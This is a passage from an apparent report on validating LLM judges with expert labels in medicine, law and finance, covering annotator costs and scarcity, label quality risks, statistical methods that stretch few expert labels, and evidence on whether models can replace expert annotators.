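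In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten, its discussion paper proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Expert labels would probably matter at both stages. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the proposal drew more than 500 comments.

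Guidance in finance and law also addresses expert review. In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance asking banks to have their models challenged by informed people who were independent of the developers. It covered the review of whole models and did not specify how experts should label individual outputs. In law, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises lawyers to check generative AI output to a degree that suits the task. That makes the individual lawyer responsible for each piece of work, but it does not specify how many lawyers the developer of a legal assistant should use to validate its automated judge, or what to do when those lawyers disagree.

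## What expert labels cost and why they are scarce

Having several qualified people label each answer multiplies the cost of labeling, which is the most expensive part of judge validation. Papers and news reports give hourly rates for experts that range from $15 to $500. Many of these rates were advertised or assumed, and few are what an expert actually earned.

### Advertised rates and actual pay

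AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the hourly rates that annotation platforms advertise. These were the highest and lowest platform medians on 4 December 2026:

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |

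Part of each gap probably exists because the platforms hire in different countries. But the gap is still large among roles open to US residents, where the platforms' medians for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The platforms may also recruit for different jobs within a field, since medicine includes both nurses and surgeons.

Individual listings go higher. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. In July, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) described a listing for experienced financial advisers at $90 to $150 an hour, which InvestmentNews had not verified. It is hard to tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work an annotator will get, or whether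 the platform pays for training and waiting time.

Researchers sometimes publish what they paid annotators. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour and undergraduates $7, all hired through an annotation service. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for drafting contracts, paid students $20 to $35 an hour. Its 12 experienced attorneys worked for free, although two of them rated every item and panels of three to six lawyers settled the disagreements, so a budget based on ACORD's payroll would badly underestimate the cost of repeating the project.

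The highest figure for doctors is hard to verify. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, citing *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), in which oncologists matched lung cancer patients to treatment guidelines. *CancerGUIDE* reports that the oncologists were paid but gives no rate. Alyssa Unell worked on both papers, so the $500 may come from direct knowledge of the project. It could also be what the data vendors charged, which would be more than the oncologists received.

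The best-known price for a legal dataset is an estimate too. *CUAD* (2021) values its dataset of more than 500 contracts, in which legal experts marked 41 types of clause, at over $2 million. The estimate assumes that people reviewed each of the 9,283 pages at least four times, at five to ten minutes a page and $500 an hour. Those assumptions give $1.5 million to $3.1 million, so $2 million is not as conservative as the paper suggests. Law students did part of the work, and they would have cost much less than $500 an hour. The estimate is closer to what a law firm might charge for the same hours than to what the project spent.

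### A budget for 100 harmful answers

Suppose 2% of a medical chatbot's answers are harmful, and its developer wants to know how many of those an LLM judge would miss. To find 100 harmful answers to test the judge on, experts would have to read about 5,000 answers. At ten minutes each, that would take about 833 hours. At $200 an hour, it would cost about $167,000 with one expert reading each answer, or $500,000 with three.

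Lay annotators could read the same answers for $10,000 at $12 an hour, the lowest platform median for English-language work on the rate card, but they would overlook many of the harmful ones. Reading only the answers the judge flagged would also be cheap, but it could not reveal what the judge missed.

Even a perfect result on the 100 harmful answers would leave some doubt. A judge that misses 3% of harmful answers still has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.048. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

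upper limit ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is about 3/n.

A judge that caught all 100 could therefore still have a miss rate of about 3%. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, 2,000 of them harmful, the judge might miss 60 a month. The table shows what it costs to lower that limit, provided the judge never misses:

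| Upper limit on miss rate | Harmful answers needed | Answers to read | One expert per answer | Three experts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,500 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 3% | 100 | 5,000 | $167,000 | $500,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

If the judge missed five of the 100, the upper limit would be about 10% instead of 3%. These limits apply only to harmful answers that the experts recognised.

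The budget depends as much on how long each label takes as on the hourly rate. LexPilot's experts each checked 800 consultations in 15 hours, about 68 seconds per consultation, to decide whether the client had supplied enough information. At that speed and $15 an hour, 5,000 items would cost about $1,400. The oncologists in CancerGUIDE averaged 46.5 minutes per case because each patient's notes ran to roughly 9,000 words. At that speed and $500 an hour, 5,000 items would cost $1.9 million. *Metric Match* assumes five minutes per label in its medical example, where 25 labels cost about $1,042. At the CancerGUIDE oncologists' pace, the same 25 labels would cost nearly $9,700. A developer should time an expert on 20 or 30 real answers before setting a budget.

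### Why money alone does not remove the bottleneck

A practising physician might have five hours a week to spare. At that rate, the 833 hours in the example would take one physician more than three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced both the chatbot and the judge. Hiring 20 physicians would shorten this to about two months, but the developer would have to find, train and compare 20 people.

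Annotation also competes with better-paid or more urgent work. A junior lawyer whose firm bills clients $500 an hour receives only part of that, so an evening of annotation at $141 may still appeal. The firm has less reason to agree if the annotation displaces client work. A hospital cannot easily release an oncologist from a clinic at any price if nobody else can see the patients.

Some kinds of expertise are rare. A test of advice on Scottish tenancies needs Scottish housing lawyers, and paying more will not increase their number before a product launch. PRBench covers 114 countries and territories with 182 contributors, so many jurisdictions can have had only one or two contributors, or none who had practised there.

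Existing benchmarks are also unevenly spread across occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks that make up each US occupation. Five of the seven legal occupations had at least one task covered, but only 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners did. Mercor sells expert data and so benefits from pointing out gaps. It also included only benchmarks in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question, which would exclude HealthBench. Still, a developer building an assistant for one of the other 77 healthcare occupations may have to commission labels from scratch.

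Privacy and confidentiality rules limit what outside experts may see. Before sharing patient records for annotation, US hospitals generally have to remove identifying details, obtain permission, or sign agreements that restrict how the records are used. The removed details can include facts an expert needs, such as exact dates. In law, showing a client's confidential documents to an outside annotator may breach the lawyer's duty to the client and can weaken the client's right to keep them out of court.

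These restrictions continue after labelling. The patient data in CancerGUIDE was de-identified, but its licence forbids public release. Unell and colleagues also had to remove a worked example from their published instructions because of the licence on the treatment guidelines. Other researchers therefore cannot reuse the labels or check them against the patients' notes, and anyone who wants a similar test has to pay oncologists again.

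Contracts and professional duties rule out some of the remaining candidates. Many employers forbid outside work or require approval for it. US brokers generally have to notify their firm before taking outside work related to investments. A lawyer whose firm is suing an AI company could hardly accept paid annotation work from that company.

Large projects are still possible. OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for HealthBench, and VeriFact used 1,618 hours of clinicians' time. A well-funded organisation can usually find enough general physicians or commercial lawyers. The shortage is worse in narrow specialties and small jurisdictions, and for small developers and anyone who needs new labels every few months.

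### The market for expert annotators

Most developers find experts through companies that recruit them as contractors. Scale AI, which published PRBench and runs the platform Outlier, began by labelling images for self-driving cars. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and some of Meta's competitors then moved their business elsewhere. Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake AI and Micro1 offer similar services.

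The market has grown quickly. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is actual pay, and it averages about $133 per contractor per day, less than many expert listings offer for an hour's work. Many contractors must therefore work short hours, earn much lower rates, or both. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, the site where Szymanski and colleagues recruited their lay users.

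Companies that train models and organizations that evaluate them hire from the same pool of experts. The $400 listing for civil rights attorneys was for work helping to train new systems, and the adviser listing was for work designing, testing and refining AI for wealth management. A hospital that wants a few hundred labels to check its own automated judge has to compete for specialists with AI companies that can offer months of work.

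Earnings are very uneven. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more, but calls the work precarious and says that even elite workers are expendable. The contractors it describes include professionals facing layoffs, full-time employees working in their spare hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other jobs.

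This mix affects the labels, because a laid-off banker may have decades of experience while a recent law graduate may have none. Developers should ask a platform who will do the work, since they can't tell this from an average hourly rate.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers US data workers in general, most of whom have less bargaining power than a radiologist. It lists complaints about low wages, unpaid training, waiting for work, unclear evaluation standards and time pressure. Contractors have also sued Scale AI and Surge AI, arguing that the companies should have treated them as employees. An expert who can lose access to work without explanation has little reason to tell the client that a rubric is wrong or that ten minutes is too little time for a task.

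### False credentials, rushed work and pasted answers

A developer who buys labels through a platform usually doesn't meet the annotators. The platform may rely on a CV and an online interview to vet them, and a licensed annotator could let someone else use the account. Public registers make it fairly easy to check whether a US doctor or lawyer holds a licence, but they don't show whether that person is doing the labelling. CancerGUIDE confirmed its physicians' certification in official registries and also tested their oncology knowledge.

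Annotators who are paid a fixed amount per answer earn more by reading faster, and those paid by the hour may still have to rush to meet a quota. Fast work can still be careful, depending on the task. An annotator may need only 68 seconds to see that a client forgot to mention a date, but not be able to check a complicated prescription against a patient's history in that time. Timing records are therefore most useful when the developer compares them with a careful expert's time on the same task.

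The third risk is that annotators paste in a model's answer. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers to summarise medical research abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment with other colleagues, about 30% of workers used one when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

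Those workers were not physicians or lawyers, and they wrote summaries instead of grading answers, so the percentages may not apply to expert labels. Experts have more professional reputation to lose, but current models are far better and more tempting to use than those of 2023. The magazine *Inc.* reported in June 2025 that a Scale AI project for Google, intended for qualified experts, had attracted many unqualified contributors, some of whom submitted gibberish or chatbot text. Scale AI disputed the report and said it removed such work before delivery.

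When expert labels are used to validate a judge, a label pasted from a model does more damage than an ordinary mistake. Suppose a judge and an expert agree on 80 of 100 answers. If the expert instead copies the verdicts on 30 typical answers from the model the judge uses, and that model gives the same verdicts both times, agreement rises to about 86 even though the judge has not improved. Copying from a different model would usually raise agreement by less, depending on how many errors the two models share.

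For CancerGUIDE, Unell and colleagues banned annotators from using AI and enforced the ban with time-tracking software and periodic screenshots. This would discourage casual copying, but the screenshots would not show a chatbot on a phone. Developers can also ask annotators to explain a sample of their verdicts in a live conversation. This takes more expert time, but someone who pasted a verdict from a chatbot will struggle to explain why a particular omission mattered.

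### Small samples and single raters

For *CancerGUIDE*, thirteen physicians with an average of 13 years of clinical experience spent more than 130 hours on 121 cases. Only 11 cases had two annotators, who chose the same final treatment in seven of them. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 89%. For the other 110 cases, one physician's reading served as the correct answer. A second reading of those cases would have taken about 85 hours and cost roughly $43,000 at $500 an hour.

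The sample was also too small to rank most of the models. Seven of the eight chose the same treatment as the physicians in 30% to 36% of cases, each with a standard error of about four points. Halving that error would take four times as many cases, or about 375 hours of annotation.

Other researchers save money by doing the expert work themselves. The physician who audited ClinicalBench's reference answers belonged to the research team, and the human raters for *Beyond Case Law* were two of its authors. They may know the material better than anyone a platform could supply, but they also know what the study is meant to find, and an outside expert might have judged a borderline answer differently.

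The cost of labels probably also influences which questions researchers study. Experts can check a short answer against a reference in a minute or two, while the professionals in GDPval needed more than an hour for each comparison. With $10,000, a researcher can buy 50 hours of expert time at $200 an hour, enough for 1,500 two-minute verdicts or fewer than 50 comparisons of long professional documents. This may help explain why there is more evidence about whether automated judges can apply a criterion than about whether they can assess complete legal or financial advice.

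The experiments in *Metric Match* assume a developer can afford five to 50 human labels. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 50 will contain one harmful answer on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

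## How to get more from a small number of expert labels

A developer who can afford only 200 expert labels can still have an LLM judge grade thousands of outputs for a few cents each. The judge's grades may be biased, but several statistical methods combine them with the more trustworthy expert labels to get a more precise result than the expert labels would give alone.

These methods all need some expert labels. Suppose a judge passes 80% of one model's answers and 70% of another's. If the judge is always right, 80% and 70% of the answers are good. If it passes every good answer and half of the bad ones, the true shares are 60% and 40%. The verdicts fit both explanations equally well. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved that pass-or-fail verdicts can still rank the models correctly if the judge has the same error rates for every model and is more likely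 to pass a good answer than a bad one. With three or more grades, even the ranking generally cannot be recovered without further knowledge, however many answers the judge grades.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The best-known way to combine the two kinds of label is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge grades all the outputs, and experts grade a small random sample of them. The average gap between experts and judge on the sample then corrects the judge's overall average:

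estimate = judge's average on all outputs + (experts' average − judge's average) on the sample

Suppose an automated judge passes 80% of 20,000 answers. Experts pass 81% of a random sample of 200 of them, and the judge passes 83% of the same sample. The judge's pass rate on the sample is two points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 answers is 78%.

The precision of the estimate depends on how much the gap varies from one answer to the next:

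variance = variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of the gap / n

N is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, and n is the number of expert labels. When N is very large, the first term is close to zero. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

This correction can also make the result less precise. In the example, the judge passed 83% of the sample but only 80% of all answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The correction therefore lowers the experts' 81% by the full three points. If the judge is often wrong, its verdicts are weak evidence about the sample, and a smaller adjustment is better. A tuned version applies only a fraction w of it:

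tuned estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

The best w is the covariance between the judge's and experts' scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. If the judge is useless, w is close to zero and the estimate is simply the experts' average. With the best w and a very large N, the expert labels do the work of a larger number, by a factor of

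gain = 1 / (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The table shows what 200 expert labels are worth if 80% of the answers are good and the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. Without a judge, the margin of error would be 5.5 points.

| Agreement with experts | Correlation | Margin, full correction | Margin, tuned | 200 labels do the work of |
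|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.84 | 3.1 points | 3.0 points | about 690 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 4.4 points | 4.0 points | about 380 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 6.2 points | 5.1 points | about 230 |
| 70% | 0.06 | 7.6 points | 5.5 points | about 200 |

For the judge with 90% agreement, the squared correlation is 0.47 and the gain is 1.9. At 70% agreement there is almost no gain, because chance alone would produce 68% agreement. When the judge and the experts pass the same share of answers, as they do here, the correlation equals Cohen's kappa. Kappa is therefore a better guide than percent agreement to how many labels a judge will save.

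Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about the judge's accuracy, and a bad judge only widens the margin of error. But the experts must label a random sample of the outputs that the judge grades, and the judge must be developed without those labels. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge matches the 200 expert verdicts, the gap between judge and experts will be smaller on those 200 answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

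The number of outputs the judge should grade depends on how much each verdict costs. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best ratio of expert labels to judge verdicts for the full correction. If an expert label costs $33, a verdict costs five cents and the judge agrees with experts 90% of the time, experts should label about one in 20 of the answers the judge grades. With 200 expert labels, the judge should grade about 4,000 answers.

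For pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge isn't worth using with the full correction when its rate of disagreement with experts exceeds roughly the variance of the expert labels, which is the share of good answers multiplied by the share of bad ones. In the table's example that variance is 0.16, so the judge has to agree with experts more than 84% of the time. If only 2% of answers are harmful, it has to agree more than 98% of the time. The tuned version avoids making the estimate worse in such cases, though a developer has to estimate w from the same few labels.

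### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass-or-fail verdicts and a random expert sample, no unbiased method is more precise than the tuned estimator. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' is at most 0.5. The tuned estimator can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision, no matter how many outputs the judge grades.

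Suppose a new model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and the judge is wrong about 50 of the 1,000. The judge is most useful if it flags all 50 bad answers and its 50 mistakes are all false alarms. Even then, half of its flags are wrong, and the gain is 1.9. If it instead misses 25 bad answers and raises 25 false alarms, the gain falls to 1.3, although it still agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

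This matters most for frontier models, since a newly released model may be better than any available judge. A test that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge would then still need at least 500 with one. The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, as in the example with 80% good answers and 90% agreement, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most four, but in that example the factor was only 1.9.

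In experiments on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot replies, GPT-4's verdicts never achieved a gain of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it assigned to an answer raised the gain, to slightly above two for a model five points less accurate than the judge. These models are from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it tests, so better judges still face the limit if the tested models improve as well.

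The limit assumes that grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. Grading is often easier, especially if the judge has an expert's reference answer. For example, a judge with a correct reference for a lease calculation might agree with accountants 98% of the time, while the tested model gets only 80% of such questions right. The saving in expert labels can then be much larger. Experts may therefore contribute more by writing references and rubrics for the judge than by labelling more outputs and leaving the judge unaided.

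Dorner and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to crowd workers. If the majority verdict of lay annotators is less accurate than the model being tested, even an unlimited supply of lay labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

Skipping the correction is a poor way around the limit, because the judge's uncorrected scores can rank models in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can overstate one model's score by ten points and understate another's by ten, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. In the worst case, the judge reverses the order, which happens when it grades against its own answers and every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. The judge then marks those additional correct answers wrong, so better models get lower scores.

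### Choosing which outputs experts read

With a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the experts' average needs no adjustment. However, experts spend most of their time on routine answers.

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, for example by risk, and samples each group separately. Suppose 1,000 of a medical chatbot's 10,000 answers concern drug doses. Experts read 100 of those and find 20 bad ones, then read 100 of the other 9,000 and find two. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all answers gives an estimate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. The unweighted rate, 22 out of 200 or 11%, is almost three times as high because dose answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all answers.

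In this example, stratifying hardly improves the overall estimate, which has a margin of about 2.6 points either way. But the developer learns more about doses, because a random sample of 200 would have included only about 20 dose questions.

A third option is to send experts more of the answers the judge scores with low confidence. In their study of costs, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the chance of an expert reading an answer should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and that experts should read every answer whose expected error is above a certain level. If the judge is wrong on 1% of its high-confidence verdicts and 25% of its low-confidence ones, experts should read the low-confidence group five times as often, because the square roots of 0.01 and 0.25 are 0.1 and 0.5.

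Each correction, meaning the gap between the expert's verdict and the automated judge's, must be weighted by the inverse of that answer's chance of being selected for expert review. If an answer had a one-in-ten chance, its correction counts ten times because it also represents nine similar answers that no expert read. Every answer needs some chance of selection. If experts read only answers with low-confidence verdicts from the judge, they will miss the bad answers that it passes with high confidence, and weighting cannot correct for those errors.

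Very small chances of expert review are also a problem. If experts read 1% of the confident verdicts on 10,000 answers, each error they find moves the estimate by one percentage point. The method saves labels only if the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues list poor confidence estimates as a practical obstacle, along with the difficulty of setting these chances before any expert labels exist.

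*Metric Match* selects a sample for a different purpose, to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Unell and colleagues have several other models score all the outputs and calculate how well the judge's scores correlate with theirs. They then draw 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford to have labeled and repeat the calculation on each. People label the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the full set.

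Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It was less helpful for deciding whether a judge exceeded a required level of reliability, where it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons. Its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased, but that is a reasonable trade with five to 50 labels because chance errors are so large in samples of that size.

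But this method relies on other models to identify a typical subset. If those models overlook the same missing drug warnings as the judge, a subset can look representative even when it includes no answers with that error. The labels are also useful only for evaluating the judge. To estimate what share of the answers is harmful, a developer should draw a separate random or properly weighted sample.

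### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction is unstable when there are few expert labels. Constrained maximum likelihood, the method by Shen and colleagues, estimates the share of bad answers together with the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It chooses the values that make all the observed verdicts most probable, including those on answers that only the judge graded, and restricts the judge's error rates to ranges that the expert labels make plausible.

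The limits narrow as experts label more answers. If experts found ten bad answers and the judge caught seven, the method would limit the estimated sensitivity to between about 51% and 82%. If the judge caught 70 out of 100, the range would be about 64% to 75%. These are 75% intervals, so the true sensitivity will fall outside them fairly often, and the estimate will then be biased. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random variation.

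In their tests, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that sets separate limits for answers the judge is more confident about and those it is less confident about lowered it by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, so the method is a sensible choice for rare faults. However, it cannot supply information that the sample lacks, and if the experts saw only one bad answer, the judge's sensitivity would still be almost unknown.

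### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A developer may want to know whether the judge is good enough to replace an annotator, rather than how good the application is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 outputs. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person's labels and the judge's match those of the others. The judge gets an allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators.

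Suppose three doctors label 100 answers. The test leaves out one doctor and compares how well that doctor and the judge match the other two. They match equally well on 68 answers, the doctor does better on 20, and the judge does better on 12. The doctor is at least as good as the judge on 88% of answers, and the judge is at least as good as the doctor on 80%. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 points for experts, which lowers the doctor's 88% to 68%, below the judge's 80%. If the results for the other two doctors are similar, the judge passes, even though each doctor did better more often than the judge did. The judge would fail with only 50 answers, or with an allowance of 10 points.

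The recommended allowance for crowd workers is ten points, lower than for experts, so a judge faces an easier test against experts. The reason for the difference is that expert labels cost more, so the judge saves more money by replacing them. Mistakes in medicine and law are also more serious, and Calderon and colleagues accept that this can justify a different value. In their experiments, nearly every judge failed with an allowance below five points and nearly every judge passed with one above 30, so a pass means little unless the allowance is reported too.

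Results also varied by criterion. On images of skin lesions, all the judges passed when assessing colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A dermatologist needs all of these to assess a possible melanoma.

A developer with only one expert can use a variant of the test that compares the judge with less qualified annotators to see which matches the expert better. Passing shows that the judge is a better substitute for the expert than those annotators, which is useful if the developer was about to hire them. It doesn't show that the judge is as good as a second expert.

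A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to label every output, which busy specialists can rarely do. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Eighteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Few of the 20 datasets resemble professional work, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models can judge outputs in law or medicine.

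Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement among the annotators is below 0.2, because even a judge that answers at random can pass when the annotators barely agree. The five annotators of simplified legal sentences in *JUDGEBERT* had an alpha of 0.10, which would fall below that threshold. Tests of this kind also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators.

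### Sending uncertain cases to someone better qualified

A developer can accept only a judge's confident verdicts, rather than accepting or rejecting the judge as a whole. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a cheap model judges each case first and passes it to a stronger model if it is not confident enough. The developer chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method guarantees that level for the cases it decides. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the cases. Experts could label the cases it leaves undecided.

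The guarantee covers the judge's average agreement with whoever supplied the labels, so if lay annotators supplied them, it guarantees agreement with lay annotators, not experts. It also does not limit how many harmful answers the judge confidently passes.

Leaving out the undecided cases can also distort the results. Suppose the judge decides 800 of 1,000 answers and leaves the 200 harder ones undecided. If 90% of the decided answers and 50% of the undecided ones are good, the true share of good answers is 82%, but a developer who reported only the decided cases would publish 90%. Dorner and colleagues warn that this bias can differ from model to model, so it can also affect comparisons between models.

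Disagreement between a person and the judge is another reason to escalate. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this for AI agents that serve businesses' customers. A reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the two agree, their label stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. For one agent, this combination was right about task completion 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. For another agent, the combination was also right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for either the judge or people alone. The paper gives no margins of error, and its reviewers were not assessing medical or legal advice.

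In a specialised field, this arrangement can miss harmful answers if the first reviewer is a lay annotator. In the earlier example of 100 harmful answers, lay annotators recognise 60, and the judge flags 57 of those but only three of the other 40. The lay annotators and the judge disagree on just six answers, and they both pass 37, which never reach an expert. A developer can find such answers only by having experts read a random sample of those that both passed.

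### Who should do what, and when experts need to label again

These results suggest dividing the work roughly as follows:

| Who | Work |
|---|---|
| Domain experts | Write rubrics and reference answers, label a random sample and extra high-risk outputs, settle disputes |
| LLM judge | Grade every output against the experts' rubric and report its confidence |
| Lay annotators | Rate clarity for the intended readers, check that quotations match their sources, give a first opinion on routine outputs |

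Every method in this section assumes that the expert labels are right. If 20% of answers are bad and experts miss a tenth of those, the estimate will settle around 18%, and a good automated judge will only make that wrong figure look more precise. Some of the labels should therefore be second readings, in which another expert independently labels the same answer. With 200 labels, a developer might use 100 for a random sample, 60 for high-risk topics and 40 for second readings.

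Labels also lose their value when something changes. Luo and Gao would measure a judge's error rates again after any change to the product, its users' requests, the guidelines, the process for producing reference labels, the judge's prompt or the model behind it. The work for experts depends on the change:

| Event | What experts need to label |
|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | A fresh random sample, after the developer has tried the new judge on stored labels |
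| New version of the application | A random sample of its answers, because the judge may treat them differently |
| New task, specialty or jurisdiction | New questions, with a new rubric and references |
| Changed law or guideline | Stored answers that the change affects, once experts have revised the criteria |

Developers can screen a new judge cheaply with stored labels, because an expert's verdict on an old answer doesn't depend on which judge grades it. But stored labels can't replace a fresh sample for long, because developers gradually adapt their prompts to the stored answers and users begin to ask about other things.

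Experts should also audit the judge at regular intervals, even when nothing obvious has changed. Meta had used a group of judges for more than a year before anyone compared its verdicts on live conversations with those of independent auditors. The group's sensitivity and specificity in identifying when the agent had failed at something it could have done added up to 0.98, whereas guessing would give 1. The measures for the group's individual parts had all looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had been correcting for its errors. Over later audits, as the company revised the judges and guidelines, the sum rose to 1.55.

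## Whether models can replace expert annotators

If a model's labels were as good as an expert's, a developer could have as many as the budget allowed and would not need statistical methods to get more information from 200 expert labels. The developer would first need to know whether a model can label that well, and whether it is possible to find out without asking experts. A hospital or law firm also has to know who is responsible for the standard behind the labels.

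### The case for replacement

Models have passed bar exams and now outperform professionals on some of the work that experts would grade. At Stanford, 16 law professors answered 40 contract law questions and then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that the models won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version of OpenAI's medical benchmark, GPT-5.4 in a product for clinicians scored higher than physicians in the relevant specialty who had unlimited time and web access (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026).

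Models can also be more consistent than people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models and experts appraise 24 papers on microbes and cancer. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did. Counting GPT-5 as one of the experts left the experts' agreement unchanged, but two Gemini 2.5 models differed from the experts enough to lower it significantly.

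People also get careless in long labelling jobs. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what more than 10,000 texts revealed about the speaker. An expert later reviewed a subset on which people and models had disagreed. Most of the labels the annotators had applied were right, but in many categories they had missed about half of what the expert found. They probably missed less in the other texts.

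An LLM judge's verdict costs a few cents, while an oncologist's time can cost hundreds of dollars an hour.

In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the journal *JAMA* that AI working alone would probably give better care than a doctor working with AI. If the same were true of grading, an expert's corrections would make an automated judge less accurate. The American Medical Association disputes the paper, as Landymore (2026) reports in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*. The association's chief executive objects that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that others contradict the paper's conclusion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

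Most of this evidence is about answering questions, and a model that writes better answers than a professor may still miss the flaws in its own. The professors preferred a colleague's answer about a quarter of the time, and a model acting as judge would also have to recognise those cases.

### A judge that outscored legal annotators

Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, compared the ratings themselves. They studied briefs to the US Supreme Court, in which each section has a heading that states its argument. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated headings from 1 to 5 and justified each rating. So did three people hired through Prolific, who had degrees in administration and law, worked in legal roles and had passed a short test. One of the paper's authors, who had a legal background, then scored how fair each rating was, also from 1 to 5:

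| Rater | Headings that summarise a section | Headings that fill a gap in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Annotator 1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Annotator 2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
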